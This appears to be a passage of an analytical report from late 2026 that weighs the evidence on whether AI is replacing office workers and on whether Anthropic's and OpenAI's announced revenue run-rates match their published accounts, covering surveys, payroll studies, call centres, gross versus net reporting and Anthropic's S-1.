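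The first survey, by the consultancy KPMG, asked about the net effect of AI in a single year. Its 9% figure may be too low, because chief executives have good reasons not to tell a pollster about layoffs before telling their staff. Mercer's survey, as McEachran describes it, covered reductions over two years without specifying the cause. Few large companies go two years without cutting jobs somewhere, so the 99% figure is weak evidence about AI. Both firms also sell advice to companies that are reorganising.

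### Are companies hiring people back?

IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026) reported in July that employers, including Klarna, IBM and Ford, were reversing AI layoffs because the savings had not materialised. It also said over 100,000 workers lost their jobs in 2025 as companies raced to replace them with AI. Challenger counted 54,836 AI job cuts that year, or 75,055 with the "possibly AI" cuts. The IBTimes figure could be right if it covers the whole world, but it may be an exaggeration.

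"Rehiring" can mean that the same people return, that new people fill the same jobs, or that the company creates different jobs. It can also reverse only a small part of the original cut. If a company cuts 400 support staff and hires 60 a year later, a newspaper can truthfully report that it is rehiring after an AI layoff, even though 85% of the reduction remains.

A company that hires many people after cutting jobs may only be replacing staff who have left since the cut, rather than reversing it. Job advertisements are therefore weak evidence that AI has failed.

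Surveys have the same problem unless they ask for numbers. Careerminds, which sells outplacement services to companies making layoffs, surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026, as McEachran notes. That sample is large enough to show roughly how often HR staff give a particular answer. But a respondent who says that the company "rehired" could mean three people or three hundred, and might not know whether AI was the real reason for the layoffs. Careerminds also has a commercial interest in persuading employers that layoffs need expert help.

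Better evidence would be the number of people in the affected department, including contractors, and the amount of work it handled before the cut, just after it and a year later. Among these companies, Klarna's figures come closest, but they cover the whole company and may exclude contractors. Klarna brought people back into customer service, but its total staff in 2025 was still 2,620 lower than in 2022.

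## Do employment figures show AI replacing office workers?

As of late 2026, payroll records and government surveys show no mass replacement of office workers by AI, but they do show that American companies have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI does best. AI may well be one of the reasons, though nobody has managed to separate its effect from those of the others. These sources count how many people still have office jobs, so they are more useful than employers' explanations of their own job cuts, which can't show whether AI is replacing office workers in general.

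### The forecasts

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast on 28 May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying in an interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". It also quoted him describing a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs", which the reporters called "one very possible scenario rattling in his mind".

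The range runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so only its early end has passed. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, about the same as when Amodei spoke. The American labour force is around 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work. The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to check, because Amodei didn't say which jobs count as entry-level, and he said "could" without giving a likelihood.

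Little change in the first year is only weak evidence against the later deadline, because the forecast was not for a steady rise. The Axios reporters, who had talked to many chief executives, expected the change to come "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year", but it did not come suddenly in 2026.

Amodei has since made several different predictions, which *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists in order. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10%", which expands to fill the working day. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The January and June statements point to fewer workers, while the May statement points to busier ones, so it will be hard to say later which forecast to judge him by.

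Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a much shorter-term forecast. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that most of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". The Financial Times posted the interview on 12 February 2026, according to TechSpot, so the forecast period ends between February and August 2027.

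Suleyman was talking about tasks, but some reports turned this into a forecast about people. Fortune (2026) said that in 18 months, law and business graduates would be "out of luck". An accountant whose software does most of today's tasks may still have a job, as radiologists do. Suleyman also left unclear whether AI will be able to do the tasks by then or will be doing them in most offices. With eight months left, such widespread use looks very unlikely, because large organisations rarely change most of what they do in that time.

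### Few layoffs and few hires

If AI were putting large numbers of office workers out of work, more people would be claiming unemployment benefit. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new US claims averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to 7 November 2026, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest level on record. In September employers laid off 1% of their workers, but hiring was low too, with new hires at 3.4% of employment. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, which is good for people who have a job but hard on those looking for their first.

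Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that "we don't see significant impact" of AI on the US labour market. He had found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often hand over to Claude than among workers whose tasks they don't. Lichtenberg notes that this fits badly with the warnings from McCrory's boss. McCrory also didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027, although he agreed that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened.

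Independent researchers have reached a conclusion similar to that of the Anthropic economist, who might have reasons to play down the harm his company's products do. The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, first examined whether the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT came out. Its researchers reasoned in an article for Brookings, a think tank, that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk would shrink. After 33 months, they found the labour market mostly stable. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

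White-collar employment in the US has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to figures that appeared in November. They come from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). By the report's definition, the US now has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. It would have 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, so 1.5 million are "missing". The researchers say the gap comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

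The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at the old rate for another seven years. The decline also began in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any company could have reorganised its offices around AI. The report names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Its figures on job advertisements are a better clue. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is a small change. If a quarter of advertisements are normally for beginners, the share would fall to 23% or 24%.

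### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are much more detailed, because they show each worker's age and occupation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. From January 2021 to June 2026, they followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scores from the OpenAI-led team, and tracked employment in each group by age.

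The study found no general displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). News reports often quote this 19% as a fall in jobs, but the fall was about 11%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

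Nearly all of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, and the decline was at least as large as for other young workers. Pay hardly changed, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses or shares.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of Claude hand over a whole task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. It had not fallen in the same way in occupations where users mostly work with Claude, and workers over 40 in those occupations did slightly better than elsewhere. This split is the study's best evidence that AI is at least part of the cause, because higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce it.

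Other explanations remain, and the study is unusually open about them:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ many graduates. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, but only 9 points less after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is barely distinguishable from zero. Perhaps graduates were struggling for some unrelated reason, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at exactly what universities teach, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.
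- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations did well in 2020, when people could do them from home. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only undid the boom, and this was complete by November 2022. The other 17 or so need another explanation.
- **Remote work.** Beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would make them less attractive to hire. Two other researchers, Lambert and Schindler, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. The payroll records don't bear this out, and nobody has yet explained why the two sets of data differ.

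The gap has also grown at a fairly even pace, though we might expect it to have widened faster recently if AI were the main cause. On the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by about half a point a month in the first 32 months and by slightly less than that in the next 11. In those 11 months, AI tools improved enormously and many more companies began to use agents. The rise from 13% in the study's first version, in August 2025, to 16% in a later one and 19% now isn't evidence of acceleration, because the first two figures came from a different calculation, which compared workers within the same firm and turned out to be sensitive to how the economists prepared the data.

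ADP's customers tend to be large, so they don't perfectly represent American employers, and the young workers they didn't hire may have found similar jobs at small firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 2 points, compared with 13 in ADP's payroll records. Almost all of the disagreement is in education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, which employ many office workers, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. The result is therefore more trustworthy for offices than for the whole economy.

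### Graduates, Danes and executives

Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, said in 2026 that he was worried that year's graduates might face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years", even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. They found that recent graduates' unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree.

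People who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu also tried including everyone who said they wanted a job. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. The monthly survey reaches few recent graduates in any one occupation, so they could have missed a small rise, though probably not a large one.

The most detailed study of individual workers comes from Denmark, where the government records everybody's earnings and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including the software engineers who reported saving 6.5% of their time. They linked the answers to the government records to compare how earnings changed for people who used chatbots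 and people who didn't. If both groups' earnings rose by the same percentage, chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings.

In the newest version of their study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects of more than 2% two years after the chatbots arrived. The result was the same for heavy users, early-career jobs and workplaces that had invested a lot in AI. But employers had given people new tasks, such as checking AI output, and some chatbot users had moved into better-paid occupations, though the paper describes this group as too small to shift average earnings.

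The Danish results are good evidence that chatbots replaced few people, but they stop too early to cover agents.

The claim that about 90% of executives see no benefit from AI comes from a survey conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks and universities asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports the results. At the time, 69% of the firms used AI in some form. More than 90% of the managers said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation. The average productivity gain was 0.29%.

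The figures were partly out of date when *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) presented them in August 2026 as the latest sign that AI was failing. The answers were at least seven months old and covered a period that began when most firms had never used a language model. Managers may also overlook small effects. If a company of 200 people hires one person fewer because of AI, its finance director may report no impact in good faith.

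The same managers expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, with about two-thirds of the cut coming from reduced hiring. American managers predicted a cut of 1.2%. Across the whole US economy, that would mean about 1.9 million fewer jobs, only a fraction of the losses Amodei described. US employees, asked the same question, expected AI to slightly increase the number of jobs at their firms.

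### How all of these can be true

These studies seem to contradict each other, but they measured different groups, at different times, in different ways.

| Study | People | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | millions of US workers, by age | to June 2026 | employment | ages 22–25 in exposed occupations 19% behind |
| Yale Budget Lab, in EconoTimes | US workforce | analysis of October 2026 | employment and unemployment | no clear link with AI use |
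| Fairlie and Wu | recent US graduates | summer 2026 | unemployment | no significant rise |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 exposed occupations | first two years of chatbots | earnings and hours | no effect above 2% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | senior managers in four countries | three years to the winter of 2025–26 | managers' opinions | nine in ten saw no effect |

Total employment in an occupation can grow even when a small group within it loses jobs. For example, an occupation might have 1,000 workers, of whom 100 are under 26. If employers cut back on beginners until only 80 young workers are left, while the number of older workers grows by 3%, from 900 to 927, total employment rises slightly to 1,007, although a fifth of the young people's jobs have gone.

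The same arithmetic applies to the real figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. The 11% fall in the number of young workers in those occupations reduced total employment by at most about 0.6% over three and a half years, which was too little for the Yale researchers to expect to see in the mix of occupations.

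Unemployment figures can also miss a hiring problem. If a graduate who wanted to be an analyst now works in a café, the household survey counts her as employed, but payroll records don't include her among analysts. Fairlie and Wu's finding and the 19% gap are therefore compatible if young people have been settling for other work. That would still be a loss to them, possibly a lasting one.

Companies also tend to stop hiring before they start laying people off, because leaving a vacancy open is cheaper. We would therefore expect AI to affect beginners' employment first, even if it later replaced experienced staff. But a hiring slump among the young doesn't prove that AI will replace experienced staff too.

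### Call centres

Customer service is the office occupation where a decline is easiest to see. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* cites Sam Altman's claim that customer support would be "totally gone". The occupation still exists, but it has started to shrink. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight.

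Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, relies heavily on people's online professional profiles, so its figures are estimates. Still, eight consecutive falls after more than a decade of growth are unlikely to be chance. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who left their jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay.

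The Philippines' outsourcing industry, one of the world's largest, has so far avoided an overall fall in employment. Its outsourcing and business services firms employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and the industry's association says they added about 60,000 that year, an increase of about 3%, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The association represents the employers, who want clients to believe that the industry is healthy, but a large fall would be difficult to conceal. The total includes accounting and IT workers as well as call-centre staff.

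AI may even be helping the Philippines by moving jobs there from richer countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that "we can trade labor more easily across countries" when software makes language less of a barrier. An American company that once needed native speakers can now hire people in Manila who use software to help with wording and translation. In that case, AI causes the American job loss by making it easier to move the work to a person abroad.

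Jamaica shows how hard it is to identify the cause of job losses in any one place. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reported that the country's outsourcing industry had lost a third of its jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000. The head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025. The hurricane did damage, but it came more than halfway through the two years. An industry leader also has a reason not to tell clients that software can do the job.

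A company's employment figures don't include jobs lost at its contractors. Hundreds of people lost their jobs when Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI, according to HCAMag. They weren't bank employees, so the bank didn't have to announce any layoffs. Studies of American payrolls also miss offshore workers like these.

The decline is modest compared with what the tools can do. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the hourly productivity of customer support staff by 14%. If every call centre had that tool and the number of calls stayed the same, companies would need 12% fewer people, since 1 ÷ 1.14 is about 0.88. They have cut 5.3%, even though today's systems can handle many calls without human help. Either most call centres have been slow to use them, or customers are getting more service than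 before, or the systems work less well with real customers than in sales presentations.

### Oversold, or just slow?

The same puzzle exists for office work as a whole. AI can now do many professional tasks, and most firms use it, but employment and productivity have barely moved. One possible explanation is that the benefits are much smaller than sellers claim. The executive survey supports this, as it found an average productivity gain of 0.29%. So does global growth, which averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 3.2% in the 2010s, as the political writer Richard Hanania pointed out in an essay that Lichtenberg quotes. Many other things affect growth, so this is only weak evidence about AI, but it does rule out an enormous boom.

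The managers in the survey used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, and text generation was the most common use at their firms. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company hands whole processes to agents.

The other explanation is that the technology works but organisations are slow to change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called AI a "normal technology" in a 2025 essay, meaning that it will spread gradually, as electricity and computers did. With Rishi Bommasani, they argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat is shrinking and the bun is growing, because AI does more of the core task while people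 spend more time instructing it and checking the results.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, is an example of what slow adoption might look like. It had about 35 staff when Jason Furman chaired it. In November 2026 he estimated that ten people with AI could now do much of its analysis, EconoTimes reports. He wasn't proposing to cut the staff, and he thinks AI is much less help with meetings, testimony and persuading people. Managers might also keep employees for reasons unrelated to output. Hanania's examples include wanting "people to boss around" and not wanting to feel like a bad guy.

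Slow adoption must reflect the time companies need to redesign work around AI tools after buying them, not just a delay in buying them. If late buying were the only cause, early buyers should have pulled ahead, but in Denmark even the workplaces that invested heavily saw no change in earnings or hours. Chen and Stratton found something similar at software firms, where programmers got faster but output didn't keep up. Redesigning work around electric motors took decades, though AI agents may be able to do some of the redesigning themselves.

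Both explanations are probably partly right. Companies do seem to reduce staff where AI can do most of the job and quality is easy to measure, as in call centres, but few office jobs are like that. The economist Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects most of the disruption to happen within jobs, over "years and probably decades", with sudden changes in particular occupations. This forecast fits the evidence so far better than Amodei's, but it is so vague that almost any outcome short of mass unemployment would be consistent with it.

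Employment may also hold steady only while the economy is healthy. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated in October that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, and that most of this would happen during recessions. Earlier automation followed that pattern. Lichtenberg writes that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. If Briggs is right, good employment figures in a growing economy are a poor guide to how many office jobs are at risk.

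A recession before May 2030 would also make Amodei's forecast harder to judge. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI, so the same rate in the next recession would not show that he was right. Researchers would have to check whether occupations exposed to AI lost more jobs than others, and whether those jobs came back.

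## Do AI labs' revenue claims match their accounts?

Anthropic's revenue announcements fit the accounts it made public in October 2026, so the critics who accused it in March of inflating them were wrong. OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so outsiders have to rely on leaks, which put its yearly pace of sales in September 2026 at either $50 billion or $70 billion. Much of the confusion about both companies comes from whether a figure is a yearly pace or an actual year's sales, and whether it includes the part of a sale that a reseller keeps.

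### Pace and total

A company recognises revenue when it provides a service, not when the customer pays. If a customer pays $1,200 in advance for a year of service, the company records $100 of revenue each month. Accounting rules don't define run-rate revenue, so each company can choose what to include and which recent period to scale up to a year, for example by multiplying its latest month by twelve.

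When a company grows quickly, its run-rate is higher than its recognised revenue for the year. Suppose a startup sells $1 million of software in January, $2 million in February and so on, up to $12 million in December. Its recognised revenue for the year is $78 million, but its December run-rate (that month's sales times 12) is $144 million. Both numbers are correct. If its sales had instead fallen from $12 million in January to $1 million in December, its revenue for the year would be the same, but its December run-rate would be only $12 million.

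Journalists and analysts sometimes confuse run-rate with annual revenue. Quartz (2026) compared Anthropic's run-rate of $47 billion in May 2026 with annual revenue of $10 billion the year before. The accounts show $4.585 billion for 2025, so Quartz had probably mistaken a run-rate from around the New Year for a full year's sales. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called a later run-rate of $65 billion a "forward-looking projection", but the figure is Anthropic's recent monthly revenue, about $5.4 billion, multiplied by twelve.

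Dario Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic's business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026, according to the investment site InterCapital. That can't be literally true, because the accounts show that revenue that quarter was only about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. But Anthropic's run-rate roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and early April, and anything that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The 80-fold figure was probably an annualised growth rate that wasn't labelled as one.

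### A $100 sale through a reseller

Many companies buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which takes a cut. Suppose a bank pays $100 to use Claude through one of these marketplaces, and the cloud provider keeps $20. Anthropic could report the sale in two ways:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Reseller's share, booked as an expense | $20 | none |
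| Left after the reseller's share | $80 | $80 |

Anthropic ends up with the same $80 either way, but its revenue is 25% higher with gross reporting.

Accounting rules determine whether a company should report gross or net revenue. A seller that is the "principal" in a sale reports gross, and one that is only an "agent" reports net. A supermarket that buys bread and resells it is a principal, so it counts the full price. A travel agent who books a flight usually counts only the commission. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, says a company's role depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

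With AI models, either the lab or the cloud provider could be considered the principal. The lab makes the model, but the cloud provider may run it on its own computers and bill the customer. Anthropic considers itself the principal and reports gross revenue. OpenAI reports only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares in the US.

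### "Exceeding $5 billion"

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, swore in a lawsuit against the US Department of Defense that the company had earned revenue "exceeding $5 billion" to date. The flyingpenguin blog post *Where's Ed* compared this with Anthropic's run-rate, which had been $14 billion on 12 February and $19 billion on 3 March. It was hard to see how a company selling at that pace could have taken in so little in total.

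The blog drew on the work of Ed Zitron, a writer who has long doubted the AI industry's finances. Zitron collected ten run-rates that Anthropic or the press had reported since January 2025 and divided each by twelve to estimate a month's revenue. For months without a figure, he used the lower of the neighbouring ones. The monthly estimates added up to about $6.66 billion, well above what seemed consistent with Rao's statement.

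flyingpenguin went further. It calculated that the run-rates from December to early March alone implied about $4.25 billion, which would leave less than $750 million for everything Anthropic had sold before. That was plainly impossible, so the blog concluded that the run-rates were too high by perhaps 25–35%. Anthropic might have multiplied its best week by 52, it suggested, or counted contracts for services it had not yet delivered.

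The sums were right, but they depended on the assumption that Rao's total ran up to the day he signed. Anthropic's registration for its stock market listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), became public on 26 October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, lists the revenue it reported for each year:

- 2023, the first year of commercial sales: $41 million
- 2024: $386 million
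- 2025: $4.585 billion

These add up to $5.012 billion, which closely matches "exceeding $5 billion." Rao almost certainly gave the total through the end of December.

The actual total on 9 March was much higher. Anthropic booked $4.731 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If its sales grew during the quarter as the run-rates suggest, about 60% of that had come in by 9 March, which brings the total to nearly $8 billion. Zitron's figure of $6.66 billion, which he had used to argue that the run-rates were too high, was therefore too low.

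Rao's statement was true, since $8 billion exceeds $5 billion, but it was misleading if it gave no end date. Zitron and the blog were right to ask why the numbers didn't fit together. However, they mistakenly treated one explanation as proven when a December cut-off date would also have explained the discrepancy.

### Testing the run-rates

Because the accounts are public, anyone can test whether Anthropic was honest about the run-rates it announced. They can draw a line through the run-rates, work out how much revenue it implies for each period, and compare that with the accounts.

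The points for 2026 are about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, $19 billion on 3 March, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in late May. Anthropic later announced $65 billion, which the test places at the end of July. Between 1 January and 12 February, for example, the run-rate rises from $9 billion to $14 billion, for an average of $11.5 billion. Forty-two days at that pace bring in:

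$11.5 billion × 42 ÷ 365 = $1.3 billion

The next 19 days add $0.9 billion and the rest of March adds $1.9 billion, so the first quarter comes to about $4.1 billion.

This assumes that each figure applies to the day it appeared. But if Anthropic multiplied the previous month's revenue by twelve, the figure applies to the middle of that month, about 15 days earlier. Moving every figure back 15 days gives higher totals because the company was growing fast. The table shows both versions, using the run-rates Zitron collected for 2025.

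| Period | Implied revenue, dated to the announcement | Implied revenue, dated 15 days earlier | Revenue in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.585 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.1 billion | $4.9 billion | $4.731 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $10.7 billion | $11.9 billion | $11.555 billion |

In all three periods, the revenue in the accounts falls between the two estimates. If Anthropic had been multiplying its best week by 52, the accounts should have shown revenue well below both. The exact dates of the claims don't change the estimates much. Dating the $47 billion figure to mid-May instead of late May raises the lower estimate for the second quarter to about $11.3 billion, and dating the $65 billion figure a month later reduces it by less than $0.2 billion.

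Even the sparse figures for 2024 fit. InterCapital gives a run-rate of roughly $87 million that January and $1 billion at the end of the year. A straight line is a poor guess over such a long gap, but if revenue grew by a steady percentage, the year's total is:

(end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start) = (1,000 − 87) ÷ ln(1,000 ÷ 87) ≈ $374 million

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The accounts show $386 million.

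The forecast Anthropic gave investors was also fairly accurate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the company expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, and its actual revenue was 6% higher.

The test shows only that Anthropic's run-rates agree with its accounts, and the run-rates have had no outside check. Auditors have examined the annual accounts but not the results for the first nine months of 2026, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. The test is also too coarse to catch a single run-rate that was 10% too high for a week or two. It can't show whether Anthropic should report revenue gross or net, because the run-rates and accounts will match if both include the resellers' share, whether or not that share belongs there.

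### The third quarter

Anthropic's growth slowed soon after the $65 billion announcement. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion. Annualized, that is about $67 billion, not much more than the run-rate at the end of July.

The first version of Anthropic's S-1 gave third-quarter revenue only as a ratio, 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, calculated that this was about $16.9 billion. It also noted that Anthropic's quarterly revenue increase had shrunk for the first time, from $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion.

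Some people accused Anthropic of hiding a bad quarter. It hadn't, though it had certainly chosen the most flattering way to present the quarter, as a multiple of a tiny number from 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company couldn't have prepared full results to the standard of an S-1 within 26 days of the quarter's end, and expected them in the next version. They appeared five days later, on 2 November, in an amended filing that the Associated Press covered in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

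### The $8 billion memo

Anthropic's run-rates match its accounts, but that doesn't resolve a complaint from its main rival. In April 2026 an OpenAI memo alleged that Anthropic was overstating its run-rate by about $8 billion, more than a quarter of the roughly $30 billion Anthropic had announced.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Half of $30 billion is $15 billion, so if the whole $8 billion was the resellers' share, the cloud providers would have kept more than half of every sale made through them.

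A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce the company's revenue by only 6–10%, or $1.8–3 billion on a run-rate of $30 billion. The cloud providers would then keep roughly 12–20% of what they sell, which is easier to believe than a share above half. The memo's figure therefore looks about three or four times too high.

Nobody outside can confirm this, because the source is anonymous and might want to help Anthropic. Strauss and O'Reilly object that the filing doesn't say how much Anthropic pays each cloud provider or earns through each, and that it left out the contracts to buy computing power from the same three companies. They want the SEC to ask for both the figures and the contracts. The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic, which becomes public during the listing process, should at least show how the company justified gross reporting.

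Both companies follow GAAP, the American accounting rules, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Because these rules allow the method, "overstating" is also the wrong word for it. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, told Axios that accounting is "more of an art than a science".

OpenAI was right that comparing Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue exaggerates Anthropic's lead. When Anthropic's announced run-rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, Axios calculated that reporting both as net revenue would shrink the $25 billion gap to between $19 billion and $21 billion, which would still have left Anthropic far ahead.

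### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. They averaged $1.7 billion each, so Anthropic could lose around 5% of its revenue at once if one of them switched to a rival or built its own model.

The rest is spread more widely. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, including 250 that pay $10 million or more. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, which accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. They may have plenty of room to spend more, but they could also cut the spending without much trouble.

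Many customers pay for what they use and have made no long-term commitment. A company that runs a huge number of coding agents in May may run half as many in June. The term "annual recurring revenue", which journalists often use for the labs' run-rates, therefore doesn't fit well. It comes from software subscriptions, where a customer who has signed up for a year will probably still be paying in ten months.

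Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated in the cloud marketplaces. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell Claude to their own customers, but they also invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it. If Anthropic treats the companies that use Claude as its customers, as gross reporting implies, its dependence on these three is in addition to its dependence on its five largest customers. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, "more than 40%" of revenue came through the marketplaces in the first nine months of the year, compared with nearly half in the first six. So Anthropic seems to have sold a larger share of its services directly in the third quarter.

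Anthropic may also lose some revenue by closing the accounts of customers who break its usage policies. The company estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be doing so, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. For the first nine months, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Fried says some outside experts believe that much of it came from distillation, in which another developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The customers paid, so Anthropic is right to include the money in recognised revenue. But a run-rate assumes that the revenue will continue for another year, when Anthropic may already have closed those customers' accounts.

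The filing doesn't show whether growth came from more use or from higher prices. Anthropic charges mostly by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, but it doesn't report how many tokens it sold. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic with oil and gas companies, which must tell American investors how much they produced and the average price they received. If a lab sells twice as many tokens at half the price, its revenue stays the same while its computers do twice as much work.

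### OpenAI's two figures of $70 billion

OpenAI booked revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and ended the year with a run-rate above $20 billion. Fast growth alone can explain the difference, since a run-rate that climbs steadily from $6 billion to $20 billion over a year produces $13 billion in revenue.

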